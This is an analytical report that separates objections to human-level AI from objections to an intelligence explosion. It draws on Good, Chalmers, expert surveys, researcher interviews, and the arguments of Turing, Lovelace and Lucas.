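# Objections to human-level AI and objections to an intelligence explosion

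## The argument from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration in the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), in which machines take over the work of designing better machines and advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and sceptics have attacked the argument for it at two points. Some deny that a machine could match people at intellectual work, or hold that none will for a very long time. Others grant that human-level AI is possible, meaning a machine that does intellectual work about as well as people, but deny that progress would speed up sharply once it existed. The success of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, has made it important to know which position a given objection supports.

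### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity* (1993), Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists as precursors a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and a 1959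 version of Good's own argument.

Good started from a machine already far better than everyone at everything, so he left open how to get there from a machine that is only as good as people. His "unquestionably" is also open to doubt, because a better designer may face a harder design problem and gain less from each round of work than its predecessor did. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find, or if the process runs into a bottleneck, an input or task that cannot grow as fast as the rest.

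Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his date but doesn't settle what such a machine would do.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's reasoning as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was false. He distinguished three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

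1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a loss of interest and a ban. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because counting everything that could prevent an explosion as a defeater would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. His timescales are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

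He defended the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain looks like a machine that engineers could eventually simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Arguments that machines cannot match people are objections to this premise.

The extension premise depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning, including deep learning, seems extendible because once an algorithm has produced a human-level system, researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. To reject the premise, an opponent would have to hold that humans are at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or that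 people can invent systems up to exactly the human level and no further. Chalmers found neither claim very plausible, though he did not rule them out.

At Chalmers's lowest level, "human level" means the level of an average person, who cannot do AI research. Chalmers himself remarked that Turing could design a computer, while an average human would design nothing of importance. A system that only just met his definition of AI would therefore add little to building its successor. This hardly affects his argument, since the extension premise covers progress across the whole human range before the amplification begins, but it matters a good deal in the present debate about when machines can take over research.

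The argument requires AI that matches skilled experts without costing too much to run. A machine that matched the best researcher but cost a hundred times as much would change little. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen once AI systems reached expert level at AI research and development while costing about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that a single leading developer's computing power could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Cunningham and colleagues also require AI to make improvements at least equal to those human researchers would make at the same cost.

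This requirement is also narrower than the whole range of human work, since a system could be an expert at AI research and poor at much else. Chalmers allowed that an intelligence explosion could in principle begin with a system well below human level overall, as long as it could design better systems.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise describes the explosion itself, and Chalmers explained how it would work. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If each system AIₙ creates a successor AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, then enough steps lead to superintelligence.

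Nearly all of this argument is definition and mathematical induction. The one substantive claim is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could build. This claim rests on the assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

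Much depends on this thesis. If δ is a ratio and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines still improve at every step, but their intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point. The objection that each improvement is harder to find than the last is about which of these series real research resembles.

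Chalmers's argument needs only a weaker form of the thesis. The thesis can fail for most kinds of system as long as it holds for one kind that people can build, and it has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Measuring intelligence is a more awkward problem because it has no agreed unit, and a series that grows in proportion on one scale can show shrinking gains on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers answered that the scale has to fit the intuitive idea of intelligence. He also suggested replacing intelligence with a specific capacity, such as programming ability, and asking whether more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. Economists who model AI research have taken this approach. Cunningham and colleagues track the efficiency of algorithms, defined by the amount of computation needed to train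 a system to a given level of ability.

Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis itself was the comparison of Turing with the average person: small differences between designers seem to make large differences in what they design. The comparison is suggestive, but it shows only that a better designer can produce a much better product. It leaves open whether that product would achieve as large a gain when it designs a successor.

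A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences objected with a parallel argument, which Chalmers reported in his reply to his commentators, *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). Define a superteacher as someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The argument follows Good's wording, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers observed that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain may impose limits. A defender of the original argument can answer that AI design is different. That may be true, but it has to be shown from facts about AI research, and Good's reasoning does not establish it. Chalmers conceded that the success of his argument "may turn largely"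 on the proportionality thesis and the structure of possible intelligence. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on them.

Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't specify how long each generation of machines would take to build. If each generation is 10% better than the last and takes just as long to build, the machines improve at a constant rate. To conclude that AI++ would arrive soon after AI+, Chalmers added the premise that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

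### Intelligence, speed and numbers

Computing speed could explode without machines becoming more intelligent. Chalmers credited the argument for a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, writing in 1985, and quoted a compact 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once human-level machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings would finish within four years. Physical limits would stop it well before then. Machines could also become much more intelligent with each generation without a speed explosion, if each generation took just as long to build as the last.

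Chalmers also mentioned a population explosion, a rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers. If intelligence levelled off, greater speed and numbers could still produce much of the progress. He thought that a being that achieved in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be many levels beyond people, whether or not we called it more intelligent. Chan and colleagues combine the number, speed and quality of AI systems into one quantity, the effective research workforce, which grows when any of the three increases. Proving that a single machine's intelligence has a limit would therefore not be enough to show that progress would stay slow.

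"Explosion" has also changed meaning. Chalmers's conclusion concerns a level of ability, reached within decades of AI+. Chan and colleagues define an explosion by its pace, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the strictest definition, which requires capabilities to go to infinity in finite time. This report uses Chan and colleagues' definition. If superintelligence arrived after forty years of steady progress, Chalmers's conclusion would be correct, but there would have been no explosion in this sense.

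### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers summed up his analysis in a formula: an explosion needs self-amplification, correlation and manifestation. Each can fail.

Structural obstacles are reasons that intelligence might fail to amplify itself. Human intelligence may be close to an upper limit, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each improvement in intelligence may lead to a smaller one. Chalmers thought the last of these, diminishing returns, might be the most serious.

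A correlation obstacle arises when a capacity amplifies itself without improving the abilities people care about. For example, machines might keep getting better at programming but no better at solving scientific or social problems.

Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, leave an existing capacity to build better systems unused. Some are circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Others involve motives. People may decide against building the next system, somebody may prevent them, or the machines may decline to create successors.

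Chalmers expected motives to be the most likely obstacle. An international ban on AI research, for example, might well prevent an explosion. But it would not be evidence that an explosion was impossible, and it would not refute any of his three premises, since each is conditional on the absence of defeaters. Forecasters have to take such decisions into account, but anyone who objects that progress would not accelerate even if everyone pressed ahead has to find a fault in the mechanism.

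Resource shortages don't fit this scheme well, as Chalmers partly acknowledged in a footnote. He listed them as defeaters, along with wars and accidents, but noted that one could equally say that a system without the resources to build a successor lacks the capacity to do so. The second description seems better for present-day AI. AI research routinely uses computing power for experiments, so a limited supply of chips is part of the mechanism and directly affects how strong the feedback can be.

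### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that Yudkowsky popularised and perhaps coined in the early 2000s. People now use it in quite different senses. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, observe that everyone means some feedback from the abilities of AI models to the improvement of models. For some writers any such feedback is enough. Others require the process to be fully autonomous, and still others require the feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

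Whether Anthropic's work counts as recursive self-improvement can depend on who is writing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that the AI developer saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and added that this had not happened and was not inevitable. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that document, has used the term in both senses. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, which is the autonomous one, from a "prosaic" version in which AI companies become steadily more productive.

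The AI researcher Nathan Lambert defines recursive self-improvement even more strictly. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he requires a closed loop in which each model brings larger improvements than the last, with no loss of efficiency. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but he also expects friction to keep progress closer to linear. He therefore rejects "recursive self-improvement" while accepting most of what Axios meant by it.

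Autonomy and strength are separate properties of the feedback. Research done entirely by machines could still slow down if each discovery made the next one much harder, and research could speed up even while people still did part of it. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes a "hard" kind, in which a machine rewrites its own workings, from an "easy" kind, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs. The arguments of Good and Chalmers rely only on the easy kind.

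Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes two METR researchers, stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and replaced it with "self-sustaining acceleration". This means AI progress that speeds up with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power, and it is the better term where the strength of the feedback matters. This report uses "recursive self-improvement" only in its weakest sense, that AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve the next ones, however strong the feedback is and whether or not people still take part. A self-sustaining acceleration might be slight, or might end when it reached a bottleneck, and in either case it would fall short of an intelligence explosion.

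## How to tell which claim an objection denies

Lists of objections to an intelligence explosion often include arguments that machines cannot match people at all. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page on a discussion forum, quotes the computer engineer Jeff Hawkins, who takes intelligent machines for granted but thinks that training them will always need time and deliberate attention. It also quotes the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. A machine that matched people at everything would refute Lucas but not Hawkins. Anyone who treats both arguments simply as objections to an explosion will misjudge how much of the case against one would remain if such a machine were built.

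### The test

If a machine did all intellectual work as well as a skilled person, at similar cost, would the objection still give a reason to doubt that rapid further progress would follow?

One way to tell whether an objection denies that an intelligence explosion would happen is to suppose that human-level AI already exists, and then check whether the objection still gives a reason to doubt an explosion. If it gives none, it is not an objection to an explosion, though it may establish something else. If it gives as much reason as before, it remains an objection to an explosion. Some objections are only weakened, because the supposition removes some of the grounds for doubt and leaves the rest.

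The standard for human-level AI is a skilled person because an average one could not do AI research, so anyone who doubts that machines can reach expert level is doubting human-level AI. Supposing that human-level AI exists means assuming only that machines can do intellectual work at that level. It does not provide extra chips or electricity or make a slow experiment finish sooner, so objections to an intelligence explosion based on those limits still stand.

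Lucas's argument no longer applies once we suppose that a human-level machine exists, because that supposition contradicts his conclusion. This is not a criticism of the argument, since the test shows only which claim an objection denies, not how good the objection is.

### Five hard cases

Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, held that a computing machine originates nothing. Skilled people do originate things, so a machine that did all their work would too, and her objection would no longer apply. A similar modern objection would still partly apply. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote a doctoral student who doubted that current language models could come up with "paradigm shifting ideas", as opposed to easy ones. Most skilled researchers never have such an idea either, so a machine could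 match them and still lack whatever produces the rare breakthrough. If AI progress depends on breakthroughs, a million competent machines might speed it up much less than their number suggests. However, breakthroughs may become more frequent when more researchers are looking for them.

John Searle objects that a program could produce all the right outputs without understanding any of them. This might be true of the machine in the test, but it would give no reason to expect slower progress, so the objection lapses. Chalmers set it aside in a similar way, by stipulating that intelligence means what a system does. Searle's claim is not an objection to human-level AI either, because this report defines human-level AI by the work a system does. An opponent could add that a lack of understanding must eventually make the work worse. That would be an objection to human-level AI, and it would lapse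 too.

The most instructive case is the "complexity brake" described by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. In 2011, he and Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045, partly because of the complexity brake. The more scientists understand about cognition, they argued, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. They thought copying the brain would not avoid this problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison to a bird: a complete diagram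 of its anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

Every step of this argument concerns the arrival of human-level AI, so the argument no longer applies once we assume that human-level AI has arrived. Allen and Greaves did not rule out this kind of singularity. In a passage reproduced in the online collection of extracts *Existential risk from AI*, they supposed that it "might one day occur", though only after a very long time.

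If each level of understanding makes the next one harder to reach, machine researchers will run into the same difficulty as human ones, so the brake still applies to an intelligence explosion. It is a weaker objection there, though, because Allen and Greaves were judging what human scientists could do at their existing pace, whereas the supposed machine would add a great deal of research labour. The brake would also matter less if engineers could improve a system by training it, without understanding how it works. AI Impacts complained that the argument was purely qualitative, so nobody could tell whether slow progress would miss a particular date. The objection to an explosion has the same problem, because without an estimate of how fast the difficulty grows, nobody can say whether a much larger research workforce would overcome it.

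Another objection is that human-level AI would cost more than a person. Taken literally, the test supposes similar cost, so the objection no longer applies. That result is misleading, because someone who raises this objection has already conceded that machines can do the work. Applying the test twice fixes this, first supposing only human-level performance and then adding similar cost. The objection still applies the first time but not the second, so the dispute is about how long the machines would stay expensive.

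In an invented example, a company employs 1,000 researchers, and a machine that does the work of one researcher costs ten times as much. By doubling its budget, the company could add 100 machines, the equivalent of 10% more researchers. If the cost of the machines then halved every year, the same extra spending would pay for 1,600 of them after four years. In this example, the machines' high cost delays an explosion by a few years. AI research may also be one of the first jobs in which expensive machines are worth buying, because AI researchers are so well paid. A former researcher at a leading AI company suggested to Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries.

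The last case is the view that people are already near the upper limit of intelligence. Building human-level AI would not weaken this objection, which accepts that such AI is possible and denies only that intelligence can go much higher. If machines reached human level and then stalled, that would be evidence for the view. However, the view does not rule out explosions in the speed and number of machines.

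### Sceptics who combine the beliefs differently

The test classifies individual arguments, since one person may make several. Chalmers counted seven wholehearted sceptics in the 26 commentaries on his paper. Judging by his account of them, three relied on objections to human-level AI. Susan Greenfield feared that a machine would lack understanding, Chris Nunn feared that it would lack culture, and Arkady Plotnitsky thought that the brain and its evolution might be too complex to reproduce. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected to an intelligence explosion, arguing that ever smaller gains in intelligence approach a limit.

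The other three objected to both human-level AI and an intelligence explosion. Francis Heylighen thought that a machine would lack a body and that a lack of values would slow an explosion. Igor Aleksander thought that human-level AI was far off and that designing anything beyond it would require complete knowledge of ourselves. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might not require this self-knowledge, since they might take a route quite different from human intelligence.

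The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord drew both of his objections from the theory of computation. His main argument was that an ordinary computer can never create a system more powerful than the whole class of ordinary computers, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. His secondary argument was that human minds already lie beyond that class, so AI could never reach human level. Supposing that human-level AI exists rules out only the secondary argument. Chalmers answered the main one by pointing out that intelligence varies enormously within the class. If mice, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to it, a superintelligence may belong to it too.

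Six of the seven sceptics, then, used at least one argument that lapses under the test, and four used at least one that does not. Since the two claims are separate, there are four ways to combine them, and each has had its defenders:

- Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030 and a singularity after it.
- Chalmers, writing in 2010, would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he defended the argument that superintelligence would follow once it came.
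- Bringsjord denied that AI would reach human level and also that it could go on to superintelligence.
- Dan Williams, a philosopher, accepts that machines can in principle reproduce human abilities but doubts that an explosion will follow.

Williams's position has become more prominent as AI has improved. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls it "responsible AI scepticism" and counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among those who share it. He suspects that recursive self-improvement will be slower, and superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, than proponents expect. A responsible sceptic does not dismiss present systems as fancy auto-complete or predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. Williams says he knows of no knockdown argument for his view, so sceptics have to allow that they may be wrong.

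One of his reasons is the general principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This reason partly holds under the test. An explosion would still be extraordinary in a world with human-level machines, but that world would already be so unlike the past that past experience would be a poorer guide.

### What happens to the probabilities

If an explosion requires human-level AI, its probability is a product:

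P(explosion) = P(human level) × P(explosion given human level)

A sceptic might give human-level AI a probability of 0.3 over some period, and an explosion a probability of 0.2 if human-level AI arrives, which makes the probability of both 0.06. If progress in deep learning then persuades her to raise the probability of human-level AI to 0.95, while her view of what would follow stays the same, the probability of both rises to 0.19. She now thinks an explosion is about three times as likely, although nobody has answered any of the objections to it.

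| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Human-level AI but no explosion | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Human-level AI and an explosion | 0.06 | 0.19 |

She is still a sceptic, since she gives an explosion less than a one-in-five chance, but her reasons have changed. Most of her doubt used to come from the belief that human-level AI would not arrive. Now nearly all of it depends on objections to an explosion, which she may never have examined closely because she didn't need them before.

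One of the calculation's two assumptions is that an explosion requires human-level AI. If a machine that fell short of human level in some respects could start one, the calculation would need another term. Suppose the sceptic gives an explosion a probability of 0.05 even if human-level AI does not arrive. Her total then starts at 0.095 and rises to about 0.19, so it doubles instead of tripling.

The other assumption, that the evidence for human-level AI is irrelevant to what would come next, is doubtful because how machines reach human level matters. If they get there only through enormous spending on chips, she has some reason to think that further progress will need even more chips, and she should lower the conditional probability. If they get there in a form that companies can copy cheaply by the thousand, she should raise it. Her total would stay at 0.06 only if the conditional probability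 fell from 0.2 to about 0.063. If it rose to 0.4 instead, the total would be 0.38.

### What surveys have found

Forecasters have estimated both probabilities in surveys, though most surveys have concentrated on human-level AI. An early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

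AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about both claims. It drew 2,778 responses from researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, a response rate of 15%. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The forecast a year earlier had put that date at 2060.

Roughly 300 people answered each of the questions about what would happen once human-level machines existed. One group estimated the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Another group estimated the chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions, and the medians for the same periods were 10% and 60%. The two-year answers bear most directly on an intelligence explosion, since much could happen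 in thirty years without one.

A third group judged an argument, much like Good's, that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 53% of the group thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

These conditional answers had barely changed since the previous year. Grace (2022) reported the same thirty-year medians of 80% and 60%, and in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 54% of respondents gave the explosion argument at least an even chance. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and researchers brought their date for human-level AI forward by thirteen years, but their opinion of the explosion argument stayed almost the same, much like the sceptic's in the example.

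The comparison is imperfect because the samples were different and people tend to give round numbers, which can hide small shifts. The dates also depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the even-chance date was 2116 rather than 2047, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

More recent surveys have mostly treated the claims separately. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. To qualify, a system had to outperform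 professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. But it could cost up to five times as much as human labour, so it might not meet the cost condition in the test, whereas AI Impacts required machines to be cheaper than people.

The panel's caution should be discounted somewhat, because experts in an earlier round underestimated AI progress on one hard programming benchmark. The same institute designed that round, held in November and December 2025, to explore whether AI-driven research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the findings, which concern indirect signs such as coding scores, the hiring of junior staff and the growth of data centres. On the programming benchmark, the median expert predicted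 a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

A small pilot study came closer to measuring the conditional probability. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in pace before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

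They then made the same estimate on the assumption that AI systems had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the gap between the groups had therefore come from disagreement about whether such systems would arrive in time. The gap opened again under a stronger assumption, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts then thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This assumption was the most like the one in the test, and it revealed a disagreement about what follows from human-level AI. The study had only eighteen participants, and METR called the results no more than suggestive. Even a threefold acceleration would also be modest for an intelligence explosion.

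### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys seldom record why people hold their opinions. To find out, Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to be interviewed and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so previously. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the other five came from other companies and non-profit organisations. The team found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and deliberately included people with contrary views. The sample was therefore not random, and its percentages are weak evidence about the whole field.

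Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea of AI systems achieving recursive self-improvement, while 16 at some point voiced doubts about explosive growth. Field (2026) concludes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the researchers accept "self-improvement" but disagree about "recursive", meaning whether the improvements would build on one another in a runaway process.

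The reasons they gave complicate this conclusion. According to Field, sceptics of near-term recursive self-improvement most often argued that general intelligence may need a breakthrough, for instance in memory, creativity or research taste. Skilled people already have these abilities, so a human-level AI would have them too, and under the test this argument is an objection to human-level AI. Other doubts would still apply to a human-level AI. For example, eleven interviews mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and a machine as good as a skilled researcher would still need chips for its experiments. The 16 doubters therefore cannot all be counted as people who accept human-level AI but reject an explosion. Some of them may not be convinced sceptics either, because the figure includes every transcript that contained such a doubt.

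Interviewees still disagreed about human-level AI itself. Of the 21 who took a clear position, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI systems could match human AI researchers, while the other nine saw larger obstacles. Fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

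Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided, with several expecting fundamental obstacles, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company staff said they discussed such scenarios regularly and their leaders encouraged it. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised them in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

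The interviewees had several explanations for the split. Company researchers had watched their systems overcome one predicted limit after another. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, which have a motive to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, and their profession rewards criticism. The company researchers' experience is evidence about how fast AI has improved, so it bears mainly on human-level AI. It is weaker evidence about what would happen once machines did all the research, which nobody at the companies had seen either.

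Each group is small, so individual exceptions matter. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. A researcher at a leading company rejected the "all or nothing" picture in which self-improvement suddenly starts working one day, and expected much more gradual change.

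## Arguments that machines cannot match people, and how they fared

Long before deep learning, sceptics argued that machines could never match people. How well each argument has held up depends on what the sceptic denied. Some sceptics predicted that machines would never do certain things, many of which machines now do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the way researchers were trying to build intelligent machines, and engineers later succeeded in a different way. Other arguments concern whether a machine understands or feels anything. Better performance does not weaken these, because they are consistent with a machine behaving like a person.

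### Turing's list of disabilities

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections. One was a family of claims that a machine might do many things but would never do X. His examples included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

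Turing remarked that these claims usually came without support, and he suspected that they rested on an unconscious induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, limited to one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing thought this sample far too small. He compared the reasoning to that of most English children, who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He traced many of the supposed limits to a lack of storage, and thought that the objection that machines could not vary their behaviour much only meant that they could not store much. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare.

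His diagnosis has held up well. Present language models use words properly by any ordinary standard, and a single model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a joke. They also make mistakes, which critics in 1950 thought a machine could not do, so they expected its deadly accuracy to give it away. Turing answered them by distinguishing errors of functioning, which come from mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine working as designed outputs a false sentence. He expected any machine that reasoned by induction to make errors of conclusion occasionally. Language models make so many that people now complain that they are unreliable.

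Some items on the list, such as enjoying strawberries, concern conscious experience rather than ability. A machine might do every job in the economy and still enjoy nothing. Turing noticed that the claims about disabilities were often the argument from consciousness in disguise.

Turing also answered an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The objection is that a machine only carries out instructions, and whoever writes them must already know how to do the task, so the machine originates nothing. Turing read her more charitably, as reporting that nothing she knew of the Engine suggested it could think for itself. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did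 originate things. To those who held that a machine can never surprise anyone, he replied that machines often surprised him. He blamed their view on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

Mathematics has since supplied a clear counterexample to Lovelace's second premise. The cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, concerns networks of points joined by lines. It states that if no single line is the only link between two parts of a network, then some collection of closed loops runs along every line exactly twice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) lists the conjecture among the long-standing problems that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved. Nobody could have ordered the model to carry out the proof step by step, because nobody knew the steps, and the engineers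 knew only how to train a system that could look for them.

Defenders of Lovelace can predict only that machines will not produce paradigm-shifting ideas. That narrower prediction is still unsettled, but defenders who limit themselves to it concede most of what people have taken Lovelace to deny.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, offered something that the claims on Turing's list lacked, a proof. It runs as follows:

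1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system, and whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of that system.
2. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system S that includes simple arithmetic has a sentence G, in effect "This formula is unprovable in the system", that S cannot prove.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
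4. So for every machine there is a truth that the machine cannot produce and a person can.
5. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine's assumptions, but the result is a different system with a new unprovable sentence, which the person can point to. Lucas showed that the same thing happens even if the engineer builds in a rule for adding such sentences indefinitely.

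Turing had anticipated an argument of this kind and replied that a person could beat one machine at a time but never all machines at once. Lucas thought this missed the point, because anyone who claims the mind is a machine has to name one machine that can do everything a mind can, and he needed to find a fault only in that one.

The problem is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if S is consistent, then G is true, which logicians write as Con(S) → G. S can prove this conditional too, but by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove Con(S), the statement of its own consistency. A person is therefore ahead of the machine only if the person knows that S is consistent. A person may reasonably be confident that a short list of axioms about arithmetic is consistent. But the S in this argument would have to describe everything a human mind can do, and nobody could look through a system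 of that size and see that it contained no contradiction.

Lucas saw this difficulty and admitted that there is "no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency. He answered that a mind may assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because people drop contradictions when they notice them, do not assert just anything, and have to assume that they are consistent to think at all. But people who resolve to remove contradictions may still miss some. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent. People would also be just as confident in their reasoning if they were fallible machines, so their confidence is not evidence that they are anything else.

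The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that if the argument succeeded, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a person, even in principle, and that critics have raised numerous objections. Lucas predicted very little about what machines would do. He accepted that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that it might outdo people in nearly all respects. He conceded that the question on which it failed was trivial. Only a machine that matched people at everything, including its own Gödel sentence, would contradict him, and he had decided in advance to say that the builders of such a thing had created a mind rather than a machine.

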